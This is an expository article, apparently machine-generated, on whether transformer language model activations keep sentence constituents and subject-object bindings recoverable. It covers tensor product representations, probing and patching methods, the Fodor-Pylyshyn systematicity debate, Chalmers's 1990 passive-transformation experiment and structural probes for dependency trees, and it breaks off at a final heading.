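# Whether Transformer Activations Keep Sentence Constituents and Their Bindings Recoverable

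## What it would mean to recover a constituent or a binding

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models, turns text into long lists of numbers called activations and computes the next word from them. In a sentence, words group into phrases, phrases fill positions such as subject and object, and the meaning depends on which phrase fills which position. Nothing in the activations looks like a subject or an object, yet the models handle sentences well. This raises the question of whether the phrases and their positions are still present in the activations, and whether a definite procedure can recover them.

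Philosophers and cognitive scientists were arguing in the late 1980s, long before transformers, over whether a neural network could contain constituents at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, places the heyday of large-scale testing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers searched the layers of many models for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. They found a great deal, but it was less clear what the findings meant, because "the activations contain the structure" can mean several things, and one or two of them are nearly trivial.

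### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process using a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

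From here on, an activation is the vector for one token at one layer. A model with 40 layers that reads "Dogs jump." computes three activations per layer, one for each word and one for the period, or 120 in all. In the seven open models that McCoy, Soulos and colleagues examined in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), an activation had between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers.

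Each layer has a feed-forward network, which processes every position separately, and attention, which reads from one token's stream and writes into another's. The activation at "dogs" can therefore get information about "cats" only through attention. Because layers add to the stream, information stays in it until a later layer cancels it. An activation is thus the sum, in one vector, of the token's own identity, traces of its neighbors and whatever helps to predict the next word.

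Most current language models compute the activation at each token from only that token and the ones before it, so the activation at "Cats" is the same in "Cats chase dogs." and "Cats chase mice." At "dogs" the model has processed all three words, but the sentence might still continue ("and mice"). The period is the first token where an activation can reflect both the whole sentence and the fact that it has ended, so McCoy and colleagues, among others, look there for a summary of the sentence. BERT, a Google model that much of the older work examined, reads in both directions, so any of its activations could in principle reflect the full sentence.

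### Fillers, roles and the binding problem

A constituent is a part of a sentence that acts as a unit, and it can be as small as a single word. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the phrase "the polite tourists" is a constituent, and "them" can replace all three words. "Stopped the" is not a constituent. A constituent's position is its role, and the item in that position is the filler. A binding links a filler to its role, such as "economists" to the subject role and "tourists" to the object role. In a text about two people, a binding can also link each name to the right city.

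Bindings matter because the same fillers can be bound to different roles. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" use the same three words but describe different events. If a model represented a sentence as the sum of its word vectors, with cats as (1, 0), dogs as (0, 1) and chase as (2, 3), both sentences would come to (3, 4), because addition ignores order. No probe, however powerful, could recover who chased whom from that vector.

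The binding problem takes its name from neuroscience, where it concerns how the brain joins, say, a color to a shape. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate it with fruit. A network that only switches on "red", "green", "apple" and "pear" cannot distinguish a red apple and a green pear from a green apple and a red pear, because both pairs add up to the same four features. This is true of any network, whenever it was built. Greff and colleagues also considered the inability to bind flexibly the root cause of neural networks' poor generalization, but that was a judgment about the networks of 2020.

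One solution is to give every pairing its own vector, so that cats-as-subject and cats-as-object have unrelated vectors. This atomic code distinguishes the two sentences, but it requires a very large number of items. Smolensky pointed this out in a 1987 conference paper, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, for the simplest version, in which each pairing has its own unit in the network. The number of units is then the number of elements times the number of positions. With 50,000 words and 20 roles, that makes a million separate items, and nothing about cats-as-subject helps with cats-as-object. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to work this way. The atomic code is still an alternative to consider, because many experiments that seem to show systematic binding would give the same results if the code were atomic.

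### The tensor product representation

Smolensky's alternative builds the code for each pairing out of two reusable parts. Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r multiplies each number in f by each number in r and lays the results out in a grid, with one row per number in f. The code for the whole structure is the sum of these grids:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

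This sum is a tensor product representation (TPR). *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) covers the wider family of vector codes that includes TPRs. All of these codes add a binding operation because plain superposition does not preserve how the constituents are arranged.

A small case shows the whole mechanism. Keep cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1), and let subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1). The verb plays the same part in both sentences, so it can stay out. For "cats chase dogs":

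```
cats ⊗ subject    dogs ⊗ object    sentence

    1  0              0  0           1  0
    0  0      +       1  1      =    1  1
```

Multiplying the sentence matrix by the vector (1, −1) recovers the subject. The top row gives 1·1 + 0·(−1) = 1 and the bottom row gives 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for cats. Multiplying by (0, 1) recovers the object, giving (0, 1), the vector for dogs. This operation is called unbinding.

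"Dogs chase cats" uses the same four vectors but gives a different matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). The answers to the same two questions are now dogs as the subject and cats as the object.

Multiplying T by a vector u gives the sum of the fillers, each scaled by the dot product of its role vector with u. Isolating the subject requires a u whose dot product is 1 with the subject's role vector and 0 with the object's, which is (1, −1). Isolating the object requires the reverse, which gives (0, 1). In general, if the role vectors are the columns of a matrix, the unbinding vectors are the rows of its inverse, as *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) explains.

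Skipping this step and multiplying by the role vector itself recovers the exact filler only when the role vectors are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two of them is zero. Otherwise, the result also contains other fillers. In the toy example, multiplying by the subject vector (1, 0) returns (1, 1), an even blend of cats and dogs. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) used this shortcut and then picked the known filler closest to the result, which was accurate enough for its purposes. That method could not reliably identify the subject in the toy example, because (1, 1) is equally close to cats and dogs.

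Unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, and each role has a single filler. The role vectors need not be orthogonal. If we added a verb role with the vector (0, 1), object would equal subject plus verb. Any u whose dot product with both subject and verb is 0 would then also have a dot product of 0 with object, so the object could no longer be isolated. Three independent roles need vectors of at least three numbers. With more roles than dimensions, a TPR degrades gradually, and McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can stay accurate in practice when the roles are not independent. The fillers only need to be distinct. Cats and kittens can have nearly the same vector, which is useful because similar sentences then get similar codes.

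An activation is a single vector with no visible rows and columns, so work on trained models allows for the grid to be flattened into a list and passed through a linear map that can stretch, rotate and shift it. This hides the grid's structure, but a reader that undoes the map can still unbind. Later sections examine the evidence on whether trained models have activations of this form. The claim concerns only the form of the activations, so it could be true even if the network never computes a tensor product.

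Any claim to have recovered a binding also depends on how the roles are defined. The roles in "cats chase dogs" could be subject and object, or first word and third word, and both choices make the same predictions for every sentence with this pattern. They differ on "dogs are chased by cats", where the third word is "chased" and there is no object. If all the sentences in an experiment share a template, the results may show only that the model tracks word order, not that it represents grammar.

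### Tools for reading and changing activations

The most common tool for reading activations is the probe, a small model that predicts some property of the input from an activation. Belinkov (2021) gives the standard account in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers collect a trained language model's activations on sentences with known labels, leaving the model unchanged, then train the probe on some of those activations and test it on the rest. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the activation's numbers for each possible answer, then picks the answer with the highest sum.

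The toy code for "cats chase dogs", flattened row by row, is (1, 0, 1, 1), and the code for "dogs chase cats" is (1, 1, 1, 0). A probe with the weights (1, −1, 0, 0) scores the first at 1 and the second at 0, so it detects cats as the subject. Its weights are the unbinding vector for the subject, placed where the numbers for cats are. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, show more generally that if activations are TPRs, a linear probe for a role performs unbinding and then compares the result with each known filler. A successful linear probe does not show that activations are TPRs, however, because atomic codes can also support good linear probes.

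A trained decoder is a larger readout model, often a small transformer, that generates the entire sentence from one activation. This is a strict test, since a single misplaced word makes the output wrong. But a decoder also learns patterns from its training sentences. If doctors always help patients in those sentences, and never the reverse, the decoder can put the words in the right order without recovering any binding from the activation. The remedy is to build sentences in which every noun appears as both subject and object.

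Similarity comparison requires no training. It measures how similar the activations and the structures are for each pair of sentences, then checks whether the two measures are correlated. Belinkov treats this as a probe without parameters, so it can't have memorized the answers. But it captures bindings only crudely. The two toy codes have a cosine similarity of 2/3, where 1 means the same direction, even though their sentences share no bindings.

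With other tools, researchers change activations and observe the output. In activation patching, they run a model on two prompts and copy one activation from the first run into the second. Zhang and McCoy use prompts that differ in a single word. Each prompt states who is going to see a student, then repeats the statement in the passive and stops just before naming the person who sees the student. That person is a linguist in the first prompt and an actor in the second.

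Without patching, the model should complete the destination prompt with "actor". If copying in a single activation from the source run changes the answer to "linguist", that activation carried something the answer depends on. However, patching replaces the whole vector, so it does not show which part of the vector changed the answer.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations during a run. Researchers often make the vector by averaging over inputs that share some property. McCoy and colleagues recount a well-known case in which strengthening a component that stood for the Golden Gate Bridge made a model's output keep returning to the bridge. Such steering makes a concept more active without specifying who did what to whom. Changing a binding requires a more specific edit, which can be computed from the TPR formula. Subtracting cats ⊗ subject from the toy matrix and adding dogs ⊗ subject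 changes the rows to (0, 0) and (2, 1), the code for "dogs chase dogs".

### Four standards

The experiments in the following sections use different tools on different models, and their authors often describe the results in similar words. Four standards, in rough order of strength, make them comparable:

1. **Extraction.** Some reader can get the structure out of the activations.
2. **Shared rule.** The activations arrange the structure by one rule that holds across words and roles.
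3. **Use.** The model's own output depends on the structure in the predicted way.
4. **Extension.** The rule covers new pairings of word and role.

Extraction is a weak test because the words of a sentence, in order, already determine most of its structure for anyone who knows the language. A sufficiently powerful probe could recover the words and their order from the activations and do the parsing itself. Belinkov reviews safeguards against this. One is to train the same probe on a network with random weights for comparison, and such networks support a surprising amount of decoding. Another is a control task, which assigns each word an arbitrary label and trains the probe to predict it. The probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones is called selectivity. It tends to be high for linear probes and low for more complex ones, which suggests that the complex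 ones may be memorizing. That is a reason to prefer simple probes, but others reply that if the aim is to measure how much information is present, the best available probe gives the best estimate. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus, and uses both simple and complex probes.

A simple probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical category may actually be detecting the specific word, since most words belong mainly to one category. The same can happen with roles. If "cats" is nearly always a subject in the test sentences, a probe can find the subject just by finding "cats".

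Atomic codes fail the shared-rule standard. This standard concerns how a vector is built rather than what can be extracted from it, so the direct test is to build the activation from its supposed parts. This means fitting one vector per filler, one per role and a single linear map, then measuring how close the results come to the real activations. A good fit doesn't prove that there is a shared rule, because if the filler vectors and the role vectors are each linearly independent, the linear map can send each pairing to any vector, which makes the TPR formula equivalent to an atomic code. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this problem and address it by leaving some pairings out of the fitting and checking whether the formula still predicts them, which it could not do if each pairing had an unrelated vector.

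Showing that a model uses a constituent or binding requires an intervention, because an activation can contain information that doesn't affect the model's answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example in which a model must choose between two answers. It always scores the first at 0, and it scores the second at −2 when the first is correct and −1 when the second is. The correct answer can always be read from the second score, even though the model always chooses the first answer because it scores higher.

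Information that can be read from a real model's activations may have only a weak effect on its output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models encode which broader concept a narrower one falls under. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, linear readers often recovered the relation reasonably well, but the directions they found only weakly controlled the words the model predicted. A probe's weights are also an unreliable guide to what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe for true and false statements and deleted components of the activations. Deleting components chosen with their actual activity taken into account flipped the model's behavior in 17.6 percent of cases. Deleting the components most closely aligned with the probe did so only about a third as often.

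An activation can affect a model's output even when a probe recovers little from it, so the standards are not strictly ordered. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this mismatch and its reverse in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the objects' tokens changed the answer, although probes recovered little of the count from them. At the final layer, probes recovered the count easily from those tokens, but patching them no longer changed the answer. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a binding, and a successful patch does not by itself show that the patch moved a binding.

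A test of extension can use pairings that are new to the fitted formula or new to the language model itself. McCoy and colleagues withhold pairings only from their formula, and the language model may have been trained on all of them. Success is then evidence for a shared rule across pairings in the model's training data. A harder test uses a pairing that is new to the model, such as the word "hedgehog" as an object when every training sentence had it as a subject. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a network might form orderly codes only for combinations in its training data, so its activations could pass every other test even though it fails on that sentence.

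## The older dispute and the 1990 passive-sentence experiment

A person who can understand "the hedgehog chased the cat" can also understand "the cat chased the hedgehog". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used this regularity to argue against connectionism, the school that modeled the mind with neural networks (simple units joined by weighted connections). They defended what they called the Classical view, that thinking consists of operations on symbols, as in a conventional computer.

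### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument starts from the premise that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. They contrast knowing a language with memorizing a phrase book. Someone could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn were also prepared to bet that animals don't, so that an animal able to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

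The next premise is that systematicity requires constituents. If the thought that John loves the girl and the thought that the girl loves John have the same parts, and each part means the same in both, then a mind that can build one can build the other. An atomic code doesn't explain why the two abilities go together. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a code with one feature for John-as-agent and an unrelated one for John-as-patient. A mind with the John-as-agent feature could lack the John-as-patient feature, just as it could lack the feature "has a handle".

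In Fodor and Pylyshyn's account, mental representations must have parts, and mental processes must respond to those parts. Their example is a rule that turns anything of the form "P and Q" into P, however complicated P and Q are. They also hold that the physical counterparts of the symbols, and of their arrangement, must cause the behavior.

The last premise is that neural networks either lack such constituents or implement a symbol system. On the tape of a symbol machine, the string "A&B" contains the string "A". In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example network, one node stands for A&B and another for A, and activity in the first excites the second. This produces the correct inference from A&B to A, but no part of the A&B node means A, and a network could have either node without the other. An engineer could wire a network to store and rearrange real symbols, but Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that connectionism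 would then describe only how a Classical mind is implemented.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, found a gap in this last premise of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Their example network gives each concept its own node, and with almost no further argument they extend their conclusion to networks that spread a concept over many nodes. The conclusion can't hold for every network, because everyone agrees that a network implementing a symbol machine can represent combinations of parts. Chalmers traced the problem to the assumption that each concept has its own fixed set of nodes. In a distributed code, the pattern for "John" can vary with the word's place in the sentence.

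### Parts that are present and parts that can be recovered

Van Gelder's *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989) distinguished two ways a representation can have parts. In a concatenative code, the whole physically contains its parts, as the written formula "(P&Q)" contains the letter P. A functionally compositional code requires only general, effective and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and taking it apart again, so the parts need not be visible in the whole.

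Van Gelder's example of a code that is only functionally compositional is Gödel numbering, which turns each formula of logic into a whole number. Suppose the negation sign has the number 3 and the letter P has the number 5. The code raises the first prime to the first symbol's number and the second prime to the second's, so "not P" becomes 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Factoring 1944 returns 3 and 5 in the right order, although neither digit appears in the numeral "1944". Reversing the symbols would give 2⁵ × 3³ = 864, so the code records their arrangement.

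Tensor product representations are also functional, and van Gelder lists them as an example. Constituents can be found by inspection in a concatenative code but not in a functional one, so deciding whether a functional vector has constituents means asking whether procedures for recovering them exist and how general those procedures are. Generality matters because a list pairing every known vector with its sentence would also return the parts, but it would be useless for a vector that isn't on the list.

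Van Gelder thought that explaining systematicity would take both recoverable constituents and processes that respond to the structure inside the vectors. He wrote that connectionists had scarcely begun to devise such processes, but he saw no barrier in principle.

### Packing a tree into a vector

Some networks could already learn from examples to encode and decode structures. Pollack's *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations* (1988) described one called a recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM). Its encoder compresses two vectors of equal width into one vector of that width, and its decoder expands one vector back into two. The encoder's output can therefore serve as one of its inputs, so repeated encoding compresses a tree of several levels into a single vector of the same width.

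One of Pollack's trees has the shape of "The old dog slept on the mat". The encoder packs it from the bottom up:

```
adjective   + noun   →  R1    old dog
determiner  + R1     →  R2    the old dog
determiner  + noun   →  R3    the mat
preposition + R3     →  R4    on the mat
verb        + R4     →  R5    slept on the mat
R2          + R5     →  R6    the whole sentence
```

The decoder reverses these steps. It splits R6 into R2 and R5, and a separate test checks whether each is a basic item or another packed vector. Packed vectors go through the decoder again until only basic items remain. The basic items in this experiment were grammatical categories, so the words above are only an illustration.

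Pollack trained the encoder and decoder together as one network that had to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer, whose activity is the packed vector. These vectors start out random and change as the connection weights change. Since R1 is itself an input to the next step, the training data change too. Training checks only one level of unpacking at a time, so a deep tree comes back intact only if each reconstructed vector is close enough to the original for the next split to work.

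In a small experiment, Pollack's network packed seven trees into vectors of ten numbers. Phrases of the same type received similar vectors, although Pollack had given the network no phrase labels, and one of the ten numbers clearly separated sentences from everything else. The network could represent only 32 new trees, but a larger one, with three branches at each node and vectors of 16 numbers, could pack propositions as complex as "Pat thought that John knew that Mary loved John".

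Pollack then trained another network to turn the vector for "X loved Y" directly into the vector for "Y loved X". X and Y each had four possible fillers, which gave 16 cases. The network learned from 12 of them and got the other four right, without a mechanism for finding X and Y and moving them. Four test cases are very few, but Chalmers scaled up the design.

### Turning active sentences into passive ones

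In 1990 Chalmers tested whether a network could turn a packed active sentence into a packed passive one without unpacking it. The sentences were like "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John". The subject, verb and object each had five possible fillers, which gave 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones.

Each word began as a simple 13-unit code, and a three-branch RAAM compressed each sentence into 13 numbers. The encoder handled an active sentence in one step, since its three words filled the three branches. For a passive sentence, it first encoded "is loved" and "by John" separately, each with a blank in the third branch, and then combined the results with "Michael". Chalmers trained the RAAM on all 250 sentences until the decoder could reconstruct every one.

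A second network, with 13 inputs, 13 hidden units and 13 outputs, performed the passive transformation. Chalmers trained it on 75 randomly chosen active sentences and their passives, then gave it the packed forms of the other 50 active sentences and passed its outputs to the decoder. The decoder produced the correct passive sentence for all 50. The reverse transformation, from passive to active, was also 100 percent correct on new sentences.

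Chalmers concluded that structure can be implicit in a vector and still guide processing. A symbolic program would have to extract "John" and "Michael" before rearranging them. The network never extracted them, so in Chalmers's view it did not implement a symbolic algorithm. It was not a lookup table either, because a lookup table would have had no entries for the 50 test sentences.

The toy tensor product code for "cats chase dogs" shows how a rearrangement without unpacking is possible. One multiplication by a fixed matrix swaps the subject and the object:

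```
cats chase dogs     fixed matrix     dogs chase cats

     1  0              1   1              1  1
     1  1       ×      0  -1       =      1  0
```

The matrix acts only on the roles, so it works for any two nouns, and the calculation never isolates the vector for cats or for dogs. Chalmers's packed vectors came from training, not from this formula, so his network may have worked quite differently.

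The perfect score shows generalization only by the transformation network, because the RAAM had already been trained on every test sentence in both forms. When Chalmers trained the RAAM on just a sample of the sentences, its ability to handle the rest was limited. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, a follow-up study, attributes this mainly to his choice of word codes and reports that 100 percent generalization is achievable.

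The random split also made the test fairly easy. Each subject occurs in 25 of the 125 active sentences, so every word almost certainly appeared in training in each position it could fill. Any given pair of subject and object occurs with five different verbs, and had less than a 1 percent chance of being absent from the 75 training sentences. In nearly every test sentence, only the combination of all three words was new.

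An atomic code could have passed such a test. Suppose there were 15 unrelated vectors, one for each word in each position, and each packed sentence were the sum of three of them. The network could then learn 15 separate conversions, such as the one from John-as-subject to John-after-"by", and convert every new sentence correctly. Fodor and Pylyshyn said this kind of code leaves systematicity unexplained. The experiment rules out a table of whole sentences, but the network could still have used a table of word-and-position pairs.

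### Whether a recoverable part can cause anything

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, first published in 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) criticized Smolensky's tensor products. They count something as a Classical constituent only if it is present whenever the whole is present. For example, the written word "John" is present whenever the sentence "John loves the girl" is. But when a network holds the tensor product code for that sentence, its units hold only the summed vector, not the separate vector for John.

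Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), reconstructs the rest of the objection. Fodor and McLaughlin are willing to grant that such a vector has constituents in an extended sense. But they hold that parts which are not actually there cannot cause anything, so no process can be sensitive to them, and that the vector at most represents structure without having any. Aydede remarks that they do little more to support the causal step than ask how else it could work. The matrix that swaps cats and dogs is one way, because its output depends on which noun is the subject even though neither noun's vector is present by itself.

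Chalmers conceded that a decoder's success is a weak answer, because a system that always had to unpack a sentence before using it would in effect be a symbol system running on a network. He offered the passive experiment as a counterexample, since its network processed sentences without unpacking them.

Smolensky replied that the exact account of what a network does next describes the activity of its units, and that an account in terms of symbols and roles only approximates it. Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky worked out a related idea for grammar in *Distributed Recursive Structure Processing* (1990). They assumed only a few general principles about a lower-level network and constructed a higher-level one that captures its most linguistically relevant global aspects. Guarini's *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (1996) defends Smolensky with a strict definition of implementation,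 under which one level implements another only if the higher-level account is a complete and precise algorithm for what the system does. By that definition, a network that only approximates a symbol system does not implement it.

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a vector has no unique decomposition. The vector (3, 4) is the sum of (1, 0) and (2, 4), but also of (3, 0) and (0, 4), and of infinitely many other pairs. Guarini answers that symbol systems face the same problem, since some mechanism has to split "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces and not into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A tensor product network has the right decomposition wired in. That answer works for a designed network, but nobody wires the roles into a trained language model, so experiments have to determine which decomposition it uses, if any.

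Critics of connectionism still objected that networks can be systematic but don't have to be. An engineer could just as well wire a network so that it can represent one relation only if it can also represent something unrelated. Chalmers called this a red herring, because a slightly rewired brain might not be systematic either. He thought the important question was whether systematicity reliably develops under normal conditions, and he admitted that connectionists had no account of that yet.

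The two sides still disagreed in 1994, when *On being systematically connectionist* reported that no major supporter of the Classical view had conceded the point in print. Part of the disagreement was about labels. Aydede argues that a network that really processed implicit structure would have a new kind of language of thought, because whether the parts sit side by side is an implementation detail. But he treats it as an open empirical question whether implicit structure can support such processing.

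An experiment on that question would have to change one constituent and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. Chalmers varied whole sentences, so his tests could not isolate the effect of a single part. An experimenter with a formula for the packed vectors could edit the vector for "John loves Michael" to replace John with Mary as the subject, then run the transformation network on it. If the constituent matters, the output should decode to "Michael is loved by Mary", and a random change of the same size should not have that effect. If the decoder could read "John" from the vector but such edits never changed the output as predicted, Fodor and McLaughlin's suspicion would be right about that network. Researchers have since tried such edits inside a current language model.

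Fodor and Pylyshyn required that behavior depend on the structure of the representation, and the edit tests for that dependence. A critic could still say that only the units have causal effects and that "John as subject" is just a name for a pattern in their activity. The same is true of a symbol on a tape, which acts only through the physical mark that realizes it.

Even a successful edit would not settle whether the network is systematic, because its code might still be atomic. Ruling that out requires a harder test of whether the result extends to a name that was never an object in training. Addressing the objection that networks need not be systematic requires training many networks, from different starting points and on different sentences, and checking whether they all pass.

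## Reading dependency trees from word vectors

Chalmers worked with 250 sentences built on two patterns. By 2019, researchers had models trained on billions of words of ordinary text, and they wanted to know whether the models' activations contained grammatical structure even though the models hadn't been trained on parsed sentences. Many looked for dependency trees, partly because linguists had already annotated the grammar of tens of thousands of English sentences, and researchers could use these to train probes.

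### Trees and tree distance

A dependency tree joins the words of a sentence in pairs. In each pair, one word is the head and the other is its dependent. Every word has exactly one head, except the root, which is usually the main verb. Here is the tree for "Cats in cities chase mice":

```
chase
├── cats              subject of "chase"
│   └── in            modifier of "cats"
│       └── cities    object of "in"
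└── mice              object of "chase"
```

A phrase is typically a word together with everything below it in the tree, so "cats in cities" is the branch that starts at "cats". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Cats" is one link from "chase", while "cities" is three links away, although it is next to "chase" in the sentence. A reader going by word order alone might take "cities" as the subject of "chase". The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives a similar example, "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". This sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but "was" is one link from "chef" and four from "store".

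The distances determine the tree, because any two words at distance 1 share a link. So if the word vectors lie at the right distances from one another, the tree is recoverable from them.

The tree above follows the Stanford annotation scheme. Universal Dependencies, which most of the later studies use, instead attaches "cities" directly to "cats" and makes "in" a dependent of "cities".

### The structural probe

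Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for tree distances in the activations of BERT and of ELMo, an older model that is not a transformer. An activation contains much besides grammar, so they did not expect the raw distances to match the tree. They looked for a matrix B that would keep only the relevant part. For two words with activations hᵢ and hⱼ, the probe's distance is

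d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Hewitt and Manning computed a distance d between two words by subtracting one word's activation from the other's, multiplying the difference by a matrix B, and summing the squares of the resulting numbers. They adjusted a single B to bring d as close as possible to the tree distance for every pair of words in a large set of parsed newspaper sentences.

They squared the distance because it gave better results in practice. Geometry suggests why. Suppose each link has its own axis, and each word sits one step from its head along that axis:

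```
chase     0  0  0  0
cats      1  0  0  0
in        1  1  0  0
cities    1  1  1  0
mice      0  0  0  1
```

"Cities" and "mice" differ by 1 in all four columns, so their squared distance is 4, which is their tree distance. The squared distances for the other nine pairs also match their tree distances. Unsquared distances could not match the tree for a word with three dependents. Each dependent would have to be 1 away from the head and 2 away from the other dependents, so every two dependents would have to be on directly opposite sides of the head, which is impossible with three.

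The fitted distances are only approximate, so Hewitt and Manning turned them into a tree by computing a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the pairs from closest to farthest and link each pair unless a path already connects them. With some invented distances for the example sentence, the procedure runs as follows:

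| Pair | Probe distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| chase, mice | 0.9 | link |
| cats, in | 1.1 | link |
| in, cities | 1.2 | link |
| cities, chase | 1.6 | link (wrong) |
| cats, chase | 1.8 | no link, because a path already exists |

Three of the four links are correct, for a score of 75 percent. This measure is the undirected unlabeled attachment score, or UUAS. Hewitt and Manning obtained these scores on newspaper sentences that they had kept out of the training:

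| Source of the tree | Correct links (%) |
|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next, with no probe | 48.9 |
| Probe on ELMo's starting vectors, without context | 26.8 |
| Probe on the same vectors after a layer with random weights | 59.8 |
| Probe on ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| Probe on BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| Probe on BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The fairest comparison for BERT-large's 82.5 percent is the 59.8 percent from the random layer, which mixes each word with its neighbors but is untrained. The trees from that layer were mostly chains of neighboring words with simple deviations. The gap of almost 23 points is much harder to attribute to the probe alone. The tree can also be recovered from few dimensions, since a matrix that reduced each of BERT-large's activations from 1,024 numbers to 64 or 128 did as well as a larger one.

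The same matrix works for every sentence, so the result shows more than that trees can be extracted from the vectors. The matrix also transfers partly between languages. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) describes work by Chi and colleagues, who trained such probes on a multilingual BERT in 11 languages. A probe trained on one language and tested on another beat the baselines but never did as well as a probe trained on the test language.

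However, the structural probe compares activations at different tokens, whereas a tensor product representation encodes a whole sentence in one vector. A high UUAS is therefore not evidence that any single activation encodes a whole sentence.

### Adding direction and type

"The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same tree distances, because each noun is one link from "chases" in both. Even a perfect structural probe would therefore not show who chased whom.

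Hewitt and Manning recovered part of the missing information by training another matrix so that the squared length of a word's transformed vector matches the word's depth, which is the number of links between the word and the root. In the coordinates above, "cities" has squared length 3 and is three links from the root. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent. The word with the least depth is the root, and this probe identified it correctly in about 90 percent of sentences for BERT-large. But "cat" and "mouse" are both at depth 1, so depth doesn't separate them either.

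A head-word probe gives the links between words a direction by choosing a head for each word. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained one on each of 32 models in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*. The probe chooses from the other words and a root marker, scoring each candidate by its distance from the word under a trained linear map. For example, it can choose "cats" as the head of "in" and "chase" as the head of "cats". The links still have no type, so the probe would choose "chases" as the head of both "cat" and "mouse" without distinguishing subject from object. High scores on such probes were also a poor guide to how well a model handles grammar, which a later section discusses.

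Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the direction from one linked word's vector to the other's encodes the type of link. In the coordinates above, the step from "chase" to "cats" is along the first axis, and the step from "chase" to "mice" is along the fourth. If the first axis stood for subjects in every sentence and the fourth for objects, these steps would show who chased whom.

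Their polar probe is also a single matrix, but they trained it toward two goals at once. Distances had to match the tree, as before, and difference vectors had to be parallel for the same relation and perpendicular for different relations. To classify a new link, they compared its difference vector with the average vector for each relation. The best match gives the relation type, and its sign shows which word is the head.

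To test the directions, Diego-Simón and colleagues took pairs of links and measured how often two links of the same type were better aligned than two of different types. Guessing would give 50 percent. The polar probe reached 95 percent, the structural probe 74 percent, and a polar probe on a model with random weights stayed at 50 percent. The raw activations reached 80 percent without a probe. They think this is because nouns cluster together in the activations, as do verbs, so a link from a determiner to a noun looks different from a link between a noun and a verb whatever the sentence. Subject and object links are harder to tell apart because both usually join a noun to a verb. These two relations did point in different directions in their plots, but the 95 percent is an average over many relations and doesn't measure how well the probe separates these two.

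The strictest measure counts a link only if its position, direction and type are all correct. The polar probe got 70.2 percent of links right in BERT-large, 62.9 percent in Llama 2 7B and 60.6 percent in Mistral 7B. These figures are lower than the UUAS numbers but harder to reach by chance. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible undirected trees, and some are much more common than others. Adding direction and the 36 relation types of Universal Dependencies raises the number of possible trees to just over a billion.

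The polar code can't be exact, because its two requirements conflict. In "old gray cats", both adjectives modify the same noun in the same way. If each sat exactly one step from "cats" in the modifier direction, they would land on the same point, but the tree puts them two links apart, so the fitted matrix can only approximate both requirements. The code was still fairly consistent across sentences of different complexity. For example, the words of "The book fascinates my teacher" kept nearly the same layout when a relative clause separated "book" from "fascinates", and when that clause contained a further phrase.

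A direction that represents "subject" for many different nouns meets the shared-rule standard and resembles a role vector in a tensor product representation. But the test sentences were ordinary, and most of their words had probably filled the same roles in the probe's training set. Diego-Simón and colleagues did not hold out particular pairings of word and role from training, so their result is weaker evidence about extension.

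### Whether the probe learned the task itself

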